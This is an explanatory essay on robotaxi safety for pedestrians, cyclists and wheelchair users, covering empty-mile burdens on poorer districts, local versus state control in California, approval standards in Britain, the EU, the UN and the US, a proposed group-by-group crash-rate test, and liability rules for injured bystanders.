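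Crash records often fail to mention that a victim used a wheelchair, so researchers first have to estimate how many wheelchair users die. In 2015, John Kraemer and Connor Benton did this by comparing federal crash records with newspaper reports. If, for example, the records list 100 deaths, the newspapers report 60, and 40 appear in both, then the records include two-thirds of the deaths in the newspapers. If they include the same share of all deaths, the true total is about 150. Using this method, Kraemer and Benton estimated that wheelchair users died as pedestrians at a per-person rate 36% higher than the general population. If wheelchair users travel less distance along streets than other people, the gap in risk per mile is even larger.

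### Service, or only traffic

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was offering rides in 14 cities by September 2026. Service in a city may not cover all its neighbourhoods. In Los Angeles, Waymo's first zone ran from Santa Monica to downtown and left out most of the poorer south and east of the city. Even inside a zone, people may be unable to afford the rides. *What are the Equity Implications of Robo-taxis in terms of Job Accessibility* (Hyland and Ahmed, 2023) therefore measures the benefit by whether robotaxis can compete on time and cost with a person's existing ways of getting to work.

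Commercial incentives may widen the difference. *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which a company sends its waiting cars where it expects the most requests. Poorer areas then have longer waits, so fewer people there ask for rides, and the company sends even fewer cars. A planner can counteract this by making equity an explicit goal. In a model of Chicago, *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) found that access then improved most for the lowest-income groups. Without that goal, richer suburbs with almost no public transport gained so much that they skewed the result. The model combined shared driverless vehicles with a redesigned transit network, which is very different from a private taxi company deciding where to operate.

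Neither study counts injuries, and poor service does not by itself put anyone in danger, since an area that robotaxis never enter bears no risk from them. An area is worse off if robotaxis drive through it without serving it, and a large share of their mileage could be of this kind. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* uses Waymo's reports to the state to show that only 53.6% of its California miles up to December 2025 had a passenger on board. That share began at 36% and levelled off at 55% to 57%. Ordinary ride-hailing is not much better, since earlier research put its empty miles at over 40%.

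The public versions of those reports give empty and occupied miles only as monthly statewide totals, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can use them to work out where the cars drive empty.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls in the country, so fire crews had more chances to encounter a badly placed robotaxi there. The count therefore does not prove that robotaxis behave worse in the Tenderloin, or even that more of them drive there. But blocking fire engines is most harmful in places where people need them most often.

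### A city of two districts

Suppose a city has two districts, Northside and Southside, each with 100,000 residents. Southside is poorer, more of its people walk, and its roads are wider and faster. Human drivers injure 0.2 pedestrians per million miles in Northside and 0.6 in Southside. A robotaxi company then starts a large service. Its cars injure pedestrians at 0.3 times the human rate in each district. Its depots are in Southside, where land is cheap. We assume everyone injured lives in the district where the collision happens.

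| Per year | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Rides taken by residents | 13.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Robotaxi miles with a passenger | 45 million | 10 million |
| Empty robotaxi miles | 5 million | 40 million |
| Human-driven miles replaced | 50 million | 10 million |
| Pedestrians injured before the service | 40 | 120 |
| Injuries avoided by replacing human driving | 10 | 6 |
| Injuries caused by robotaxis | 3 | 9 |
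| Pedestrians injured with the service | 33 | 123 |

The company can truthfully say that its cars injured 12 pedestrians where human drivers would have injured 40 over the same miles. Injuries across the city fall from 160 to 156. But in Southside they rise, because robotaxis there drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replace. At 0.3 times the human injury rate, robotaxis increase injuries if they drive more than about 3.3 miles for every human-driven mile they replace.

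Northside and Southside each have 50 million robotaxi miles, so a map of miles alone would not show the difference in risk. Multiplying the miles by the danger of each district's streets gives Southside three times as many robotaxi injuries as Northside. The gap is larger relative to the number of rides residents take, with 0.2 injuries per million rides in Northside and 6 per million in Southside.

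On the cumulative view, it also matters that Southside's pedestrians were already three times as likely to be injured as Northside's and are now 3.7 times as likely. For a disparate-impact test, the regulator would compare Northside's fall of 7 injuries per 100,000 people with Southside's rise of 3. It could not rely on police records to find that rise, because with an average of 120 injuries a year, chance alone would move the yearly count between about 99 and 141.

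The regulator would instead have to calculate the effect from mileage, and the result depends heavily on how much human driving the service replaces. If the service replaced 15 million miles of human driving in Southside rather than 10 million, injuries there would not change.

The next step is to look for a less harmful alternative. If the company opened a depot in Northside and moved 20 million empty miles there, injuries would be about 34 in Northside and 119 in Southside. Both districts would be safer than before the service began. The city total would fall to about 154 because the cars would drive more on safer streets. The company could also make empty cars drive more slowly in Southside, since they have no passengers to delay.

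### What San Francisco could and could not do

Southside's residents could ask the company for that depot, but in California their city could not require the company to provide it. State agencies decide where robotaxis may operate and whether they may charge fares, and state law overrides local rules on these matters (pre-emption).

San Francisco tried to influence the decision on Waymo's paid service at each stage. In May 2023 the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2023) and two other city bodies responded to a draft approval that would let Waymo charge for rides throughout the city, at all hours and with any number of cars. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to approve it, along with a similar permit for Cruise (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares for Autonomous Vehicle*, 2023). Both companies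 could already give free driverless rides in the city at any time. Six days after the vote, the city asked the commission to suspend Waymo's new permit, then went to court and lost.

The appeal court ruled in January 2025 that the commission had acted within its powers, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment Permit*. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the judges also rejected the city's claim that driverless cars crashed more often than people, because the city had extrapolated from limited data. That criticism may well have been fair, but a city that cannot obtain detailed data has little choice except to extrapolate.

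The same problem returned on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left robotaxis standing in the streets. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on the phone to the company. Waymo disclosed that its 829 cars in the area had made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, and that 96% of these ended without anyone having to retrieve the car. It gave the locations to the state but claimed they were confidential, so the city could not see which neighbourhoods or emergency routes the cars had blocked.

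The city asked the state to make companies share such data and consult local agencies on emergency plans. It also observed that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, which suggests that even a right to be consulted becomes less effective once a company has its permit.

In early 2026, San Diego's transit agency warned the California Public Utilities Commission that Waymo's cars could block trolley tracks, and argued that cities should have a say in whether the service came to them. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) still approved Waymo's expansion in August. Staff ruled that local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding and that road safety was a matter for another state agency. Hatlestad (2026) notes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that by November a video was circulating of a Waymo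 car stuck on San Diego's trolley tracks.

Airports have much more power than cities do. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, would keep the rule that an autonomous vehicle company needs an airport's permission before it carries passengers there. Cities asked in the same proceeding for more public information and advance notice. Drivers and local officials were still rallying for a local say at the end of October, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

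The companies' main argument against local control is that neighbouring cities could impose conflicting rules, according to Government Technology's account of a failed state bill. This is a strong argument against having 50 different braking standards, but a much weaker one against letting a city see where cars stall or choose which streets empty cars should avoid.

Local officials do not speak for every bystander, either. San Diego's transit agency, which also regulates taxis, objected partly that Waymo would take business from them. The 29 responses in favour of the expansion included letters from the California Bicycle Coalition and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Blind people may benefit as passengers and, if the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, as pedestrians.

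### Would poorer districts gain the most?

Supporters of robotaxis can argue that a safer fleet does the most good where streets are most dangerous. The article by abio makes a similar case, that road deaths fall hardest on people with the least margin and that Waymo could help. The arithmetic for the invented city supports this. Each robotaxi mile that replaces a human-driven mile prevents three times as many injuries in Southside as in Northside. If Southside had the same service as Northside, with 50 million robotaxi miles replacing 50 million human-driven ones, its injuries would fall from 120 to 99.

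This is a good reason to bring robotaxis to poorer districts, and delaying them could leave residents with human drivers, who are more dangerous. But the safety gain comes from replacing human driving, so robotaxis that only pass through or wait there do not provide it. The argument also depends on the rate ratio being as good on dark, fast roads as on quiet ones, although camera-based detectors miss more people at night.

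Robotaxis are not the only way to make those streets safer. Naumann, West and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, found that the American pedestrian death rate rose by 50% between 2013 and 2022, while the median change in 27 other rich countries was a fall of about 25%. Those countries had almost no robotaxis. Naumann and colleagues recommend protected walkways, safe crossings, street lighting and lower speeds, which protect people from every vehicle. Hatlestad also asks for safer streets and better public transport. These measures are compatible with robotaxis unless robotaxis draw passengers and money away from buses, a danger that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* raises. That loss would do the most harm in districts where many people have no car.

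### Crashes are not pollution

A second objection is that pollution is a poor model for crashes. A factory's fumes reach everyone nearby and usually do more harm as the dose rises, whereas a robotaxi injures a few people severely and leaves nearly everyone else it passes unhurt. Investigators can normally identify the car that hit someone, but they can rarely trace a case of asthma to one chimney. More importantly, a robotaxi can reduce the risk to bystanders by replacing a worse driver.

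The last difference means that a map that counts robotaxis as a burden, as EJScreen counted nearby traffic, would be wrong wherever they replace enough human driving. An analyst can correct for this by mapping the net change in expected injuries, which may be negative, instead of the number of cars. That requires mileage by neighbourhood, split into occupied and empty miles, and an estimate of the trips that robotaxis replaced. The companies already have the mileage records.

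## How approval and liability rules count people outside the vehicle

Mileage records could show a regulator whether a robotaxi fleet has made any group of bystanders less safe, but not all approval rules require the regulator to check this. Some rules are based on total harm, some compare the car with a competent human driver, and some protect particular groups. US federal law has no general requirement for advance approval.

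### Positive risk balance and its critics

Positive risk balance is an approval test that requires a system to cause less harm overall than human drivers. Germany's ethics commission made it a condition for licensing in 2017. The commission also wanted manufacturers to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, but according to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), German carmakers took the overall balance as their main guide.

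In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a stricter rule under which no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that automated cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. For example, a car might leave a cyclist more room than it leaves another car.

Cycling UK told the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that it feared risk would shift to pedestrians and cyclists. Geffen reports that the commission responded by recommending that the government consider the equality implications of any decision to authorise self-driving vehicles. This recommendation is weaker than the European group's rule, because a minister could consider the effect on cyclists and still approve the car.

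Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives that may still be unacceptable. They also doubt that anyone can measure the balance early on, since human drivers kill only about one person per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A fleet's record may not predict its future safety, because one bad software update can make every car dangerous at once.

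Better equipment can also hide worse driving, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars hit 100 pedestrians over a given distance, and would hit only 70 if their cars had automatic emergency braking. A company's driverless cars have that braking and hit 90 over the same distance. They hit 10 fewer pedestrians than existing traffic does, but 20 more than human drivers would in the same cars.

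Another example is less convincing. In it, deaths fall by half, but everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. If human drivers used to kill just as many children this way, no child is worse off, but if they killed hardly any, the fleet has moved the risk onto children. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the children's own risk before and after the fleet's deployment.

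Koopman and Widen also point out that courts do not excuse a driver for running a red light just because the driver has a good record. They want approval to depend on several further conditions, including that the vehicles do not shift risk onto vulnerable groups and almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human.

### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads without a human monitoring it. The minister will judge its safety using a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) and plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body.

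The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads that are safer with these vehicles than without them. The draft therefore combines a competent-driver test with a test of total harm.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver used in the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks. The draft therefore calls for comparisons with unimpaired, attentive, rule-following drivers in similar places. But "careful and competent" leaves a lot to judgement. British law already defines careless driving as falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and Geffen objects that prosecutors and courts apply that definition very inconsistently.

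The draft also protects groups. Its sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and its seventh calls for consideration around cyclists, children and disabled people, among others. The government's own explanation is stricter, saying that no group should lose safety for the sake of an overall improvement. The word "disproportionate" allows some increase in risk. In the invented town where driverless cars raised a cyclist's yearly injury risk from 490 to 645 in 100,000, a company could argue that this was proportionate to the 40 injuries avoided overall. The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, but that duty doesn't set a fixed limit either.

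*Automated vehicles* rejects a numerical target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. A pilot with 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take more than 16 years to cover 60 million miles. The government would instead assess how a car behaves, including how it anticipates hazards and interacts with other road users. Examiners can do that before any service starts and look at each group of road users separately, but good behaviour in a test does not establish a crash rate. The minister must also report every year on how the vehicles perform in use.

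### The European Union and the United Nations

The EU requires manufacturers to get each type of fully automated vehicle approved before selling it. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a car to be free of unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users, compared with similar transport services. In an emergency, the software must not rank the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside, or weigh anyone's life by personal characteristics. These last two requirements resemble the German commission's rules, and they apply to the car's decisions in a single emergency rather than to the fleet's injury rates.

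A footnote suggests limiting total harm to one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, this is one death per 200 million miles, close to the British average for all traffic. But roughly a quarter of the people who die on British roads are pedestrians, so a fleet could meet the suggested limit while killing pedestrians at about four times the British rate, if everyone it killed was a pedestrian. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it.

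The rules include specific requirements for bystanders. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. This favours hard braking over a low approach speed. A car that slowed from 30 to 17 mph would meet the requirement. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica might fail it, because it slowed from about 17 mph to just under 6, probably a little less than 20 km/h. Yet the first car would hit the child with about eight times the energy. A separate requirement to anticipate hidden pedestrians partly corrects this, but it sets no speed.

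ETSC, a European road safety organisation, objected that the tests in an earlier draft of the rules focused mainly on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover vulnerable road users in cities. The final rules, unlike the track tests for ordinary cars, name wheelchair users among the people a car must detect.

Companies can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the EU's small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift this cap for cars that park themselves. Testers must place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, which means the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. A car could therefore pass this test without showing that it can detect a toddler, although another clause requires it to avoid all collisions.

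The United Nations' vehicle forum also adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Its general standard is that automated driving must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it does not name any group of people. The regulation relies mainly on a safety case, monitoring after launch and audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and less on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to adopt it (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

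### California and the US federal government

California issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its cars commercially. Under rules the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase and submit a safety case. The department may ask outside experts to help review the safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech reports that the cars must pose no "unreasonable risk" to be deployed, but that the rules don't define the term.

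Fifty thousand miles of driving can reveal gross faults but is too little to provide a useful estimate of bystanders' injury rates. At the IIHS rate of 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.0025 crashes over that distance. A record with no cyclist crashes would be consistent with a crash rate 1,200 times the human rate.

Under US federal rules, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal rule dealt specifically with automated driving (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA invites views on a technical regulation that the UN drafted alongside the one for countries that require prior approval. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create federal safety standards while speeding up deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

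NHTSA's main power is to seek a recall after the cars are on the road. Koopman and Widen note that recalls usually concern one dangerous feature rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate. This can help bystanders, because a low average crash rate doesn't excuse a dangerous feature. Waymo's school-bus recall went ahead although no car had hit a child.

| | Approval before driverless service | General standard | Protection for groups |
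|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (draft) | Yes | Careful and competent driver; safer roads overall | No "disproportionate" increase in any group's risk |
| European Union | Yes | No unreasonable risk; suggested limit on total deaths | Lives outside not ranked below lives inside; pedestrian and cyclist tests |
| UN regulation (pending) | Yes, where countries apply it | Competent and careful driver | None in the general standard |
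| California | Yes | No unreasonable risk | None in the mileage requirement |
| US federal | No | Self-certification; recalls for unreasonable risk | Depends on the defect |

### A test for each group

None of these standards requires a company to show, group by group, that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. A regulator could require it by calculating a separate rate ratio for pedestrians, cyclists and any other group it lists in advance. The company would pass only if the upper confidence limit of every ratio was below 1:

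upper limit = U / (b × m) < 1

Here b is the human benchmark in crashes per million miles, m is the fleet's mileage in millions, and U is the highest average number of crashes that is plausible given the number observed. With no crashes, U is 3.0 at 95% confidence. With one crash it is 4.7, and with two it is 6.3. (These are one-sided limits, because the regulator only needs to rule out a ratio that is too high.)

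If the benchmark is 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, a fleet needs 3 / 0.05 = 60 million miles without a cyclist crash. If it has one crash, it needs 95 million miles, and if it has two, it needs 126 million. The two-sided intervals used earlier for Waymo would raise the crash-free distance to about 74 million miles.

The benchmark and the size of the group both make a large difference. For wheelchair users, the table is based on the assumption that human drivers would have had one crash over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

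| Group and benchmark | Human crashes per million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, Waymo | 0.34 | 9 million |
| Pedestrians, IIHS | 0.084 | 36 million |
| Cyclists, Waymo | 0.24 | 13 million |
| Cyclists, IIHS | 0.050 | 60 million |
| Wheelchair users, assumed | 0.0037 | 810 million |

A stricter definition of the human driver also lengthens the test. If careful and competent drivers hit 30% fewer cyclists than the average driver, the benchmark falls from 0.05 to 0.035 and the required crash-free distance rises from 60 million to 86 million miles.

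Even a safe fleet will have some crashes, so it usually has to drive more than the minimum distance. The next table shows how far it must drive to have at least an 80% chance of passing the cyclist test, with the benchmark at 0.05.

| True rate ratio | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 million |
| 0.2 | 130 million |
| 0.5 | 390 million |
| 0.8 | 2.8 billion |
| 0.9 | 12 billion |

The test is therefore practical for a fleet much safer than human drivers but nearly impossible for one only slightly safer. Waymo would pass for pedestrians on either benchmark. For cyclists, it would pass on its own benchmark but not on the IIHS one, where its nine crashes give an upper limit of about 1.16. If its cars keep hitting cyclists at the same rate, they would pass on that benchmark after roughly 490 million miles.

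Requiring every group to pass makes it hard for a dangerous system to be approved, but it also holds back safe ones. A fleet with an 80% chance of passing for each of four groups has only about a 41% chance of passing for all four, if the results are independent. The regulator could also keep dividing the groups, into child cyclists or wheelchair users at night, until no fleet could pass. The regulator should fix a short list beforehand and use other evidence for the smallest groups.

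### Staged permits, pooled data and proxy measures

A company can collect driverless miles only by operating cars without a human driver, so a regulator can't require 60 million of them before the first driverless trip. But the regulator can let the company expand its fleet as evidence accumulates.

A regulator could let a fleet double its total mileage each time it completes a stage without a cyclist crash. After 10 million miles without one, the highest plausible rate is 0.3 crashes per million miles, so the fleet would have at most about three crashes on average over the next 10 million. The same limit applies at every stage. Starting from the 100,000 miles that California's two testing phases require, a fleet would pass 60 million miles during the tenth doubling.

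This would catch very dangerous fleets early. A fleet that hit cyclists ten times as often as human drivers would have only a 4% chance of reaching 6.4 million miles without hitting one. But even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 78% chance of hitting at least one cyclist within 60 million miles. A crash should therefore pause the fleet's growth while the regulator investigates, rather than automatically end the permit.

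Some existing rules could support such a scheme. The California DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, speed and locations, and requires it to report its mileage. The EU caps registrations of a new type at 1,500 cars a year. If each car drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 55 million miles a year, which happens to be near the mileage at which evidence about cyclists starts to appear. But the cap is not linked to the crash record, so a company can register another 1,500 cars the following year however often the first ones crashed.

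Pooling data from several cities shortens the wait if the cars run the same software on similar streets. Pooling data from several companies is riskier because it can hide differences between them. If one company's rate ratio for cyclists is 0.2, another's is 1.8, and they drive equal distances in places with the same human benchmark, the pooled ratio is 1, which describes neither company. Pooling data from one company's software releases raises the same problem. With a new release every two months, those 1,500 cars would drive only about 9 million miles on each one. The regulator would have to give partial weight to miles driven on earlier releases, and ask the company to show by simulation and track tests that the new release is no worse for any group.

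Proxy measures are events that happen more often than injuries, such as hard braking or passing a cyclist too closely. If human drivers had 100 close passes for every cyclist crash, a fleet would need only 600,000 miles without a close pass to pass the equivalent test. But that result would be evidence of fewer cyclist crashes only if close passes lead to crashes equally often for software and for people. A car may also pass every cyclist at a safe distance and still drag one it has knocked down. Koopman and Widen raise a similar doubt about using minor crashes to predict deaths. A bad proxy result is therefore a good reason to stop a fleet growing, but proxies are much weaker evidence that a fleet is safe.

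### The cost of delay

Delaying driverless cars can also lead to bystanders' deaths. If robotaxis could drive a tenth of all American miles and kill half as many pedestrians per mile as human drivers do, about 350 more pedestrians would die for each year of delay. A 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, popularised the case for releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. For a related reason, the British government opposes setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving, because it expects a higher standard to delay the benefits.

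This is a strong objection to keeping a safe fleet off the road, but a weaker one to letting it grow in stages. Human drivers kill about 0.13 pedestrians per 60 million miles, so an early fleet would save hardly anyone, however safe it is. A larger fleet could save more lives, but building the cars would take time anyway. Covering a tenth of American driving would require about 9 million robotaxis, each driving 100 miles a day. A company growing towards that number would collect the evidence about cyclists long before it got there.

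Koopman and Widen add that releasing self-driving cars before they are mature, in order to gain experience, shifts risk from future road users to present ones, and that the promised benefits may not arrive.

The hardest case is a fleet that helps one group of bystanders and harms another. Suppose the same robotaxis kill half as many pedestrians as human drivers but twice as many cyclists. If they drove a tenth of the miles driven in America, they would save about 350 pedestrians a year and kill about 110 more cyclists. The fleet fails the group-by-group test, but banning it would lead to about 240 more deaths a year among bystanders alone.

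Besides approving or banning the fleet, a regulator could keep the cars off streets with many cyclists, lower their speed there, or hold the fleet at its current size until the company fixes the fault. If the lower confidence limit for a group is above 1, the harm is well established and the regulator should impose such restrictions at once. If the interval includes 1, the fleet could continue in stages. When no restriction works, the test makes the regulator aware of the trade-off, but it can't be used to decide whether saving 350 pedestrians justifies the deaths of 110 cyclists.

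### Compensation after a collision

In 1962 Sandra Elmore's new Rambler crossed a California road and hit another car, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose. The people in the other car had bought nothing from the manufacturer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that they could still sue under strict liability, which requires an injured person to prove a defect but not carelessness. The court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least choose and inspect what they buy. Courts in many other states followed.

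The ruling gives a pedestrian the right to sue a robotaxi's manufacturer, but she still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect hurt her. That may require experts and years of litigation. Koopman and Widen propose making this easier by treating the software like a human driver and holding the manufacturer liable when it drives negligently. If a robotaxi ran a red light and hit her on a crossing, she would only have to show that the light was red. Cases would remain difficult when the car broke no traffic rule, for example if it passed a school within the speed limit but faster than a careful driver would.

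Compulsory insurance matters because a right to compensation is worth little if nobody can pay. California's first testing rules required each manufacturer to carry $5 million of insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). A fixed sum per company does not grow with its fleet, and one faulty software release could injure many people. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim does not have to sue a software company first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

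An injured pedestrian may still have to prove that the vehicle caused the accident. Because the company holds the sensor data and a badly hurt pedestrian may remember nothing, Geffen wants the law to presume that the vehicle's side is liable unless it can show that the injured person was at least partly at fault. ITU (2021), a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, examines such a case, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody else sees it.

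Recording rules only partly solve this problem. EU rules published on EUR-Lex require a fully automated car to log events such as emergency braking and detected collisions, with the time, place and software version. But they do not require it to log whether the software detected a person or how it classified that person, which was the decisive evidence in the Tempe investigation. A car that does not detect a collision might not log it.

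The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to obtain and use such evidence. Earlier European law already let injured bystanders claim compensation, but the new directive explicitly treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers responsible for updates they control. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

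The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A pedestrian hit while crossing slowly in plain view could therefore point to the EU's approval rules, which require the car to avoid her. Someone who stepped out from behind a van would have a weaker case if the car had cut its speed by the required 20 km/h. The company can try to rebut either presumption, and national law may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault.

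Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, but it doesn't protect everyone equally. Compensation often depends on lost earnings, so a company may owe less for injuring a retired person or someone on low pay. Koopman and Widen raise this concern about testing in disadvantaged areas, where injured residents are likely to receive less. A company that considered only expected payouts would have the least reason to drive carefully there. A rate ratio, by contrast, counts each injury equally regardless of the victim's earnings.
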